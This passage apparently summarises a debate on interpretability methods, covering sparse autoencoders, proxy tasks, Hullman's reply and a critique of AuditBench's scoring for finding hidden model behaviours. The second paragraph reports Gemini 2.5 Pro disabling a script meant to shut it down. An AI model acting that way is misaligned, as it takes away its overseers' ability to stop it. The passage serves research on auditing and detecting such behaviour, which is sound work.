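Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, want researchers to judge their methods by such tasks. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. In hindsight, they think this taught them little, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. They learned more from testing whether building classifiers on features made them work better on unfamiliar data, and found that it mostly did not. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

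They recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, and give the game by Marks and colleagues as an example. They also advise trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They made it clear that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need white-box tools.

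One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie.

Hullman replies that calling a task concrete doesn't specify it. Without a full decision problem and a benchmark, researchers can't tell whether a disappointing result is due to the tool or the task. To make the toxicity audit more practical, she suggests scoring whether a fix based on the features reduces toxicity in new tests.

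AuditBench shows why these details matter. The investigator gets ten guesses, and the 14 behaviours are equally common, so someone who knew the list could name any ten without messaging the model and be right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the best tool. Withholding the list is reasonable because a real auditor wouldn't have one, but it makes the success rates depend partly on how readily the investigator thinks of the behaviours the researchers chose. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses. A developer who has to investigate every reported fault might prefer a tool that gives one false alarm per real fault to one that finds slightly more faults but gives nine false alarms for each.
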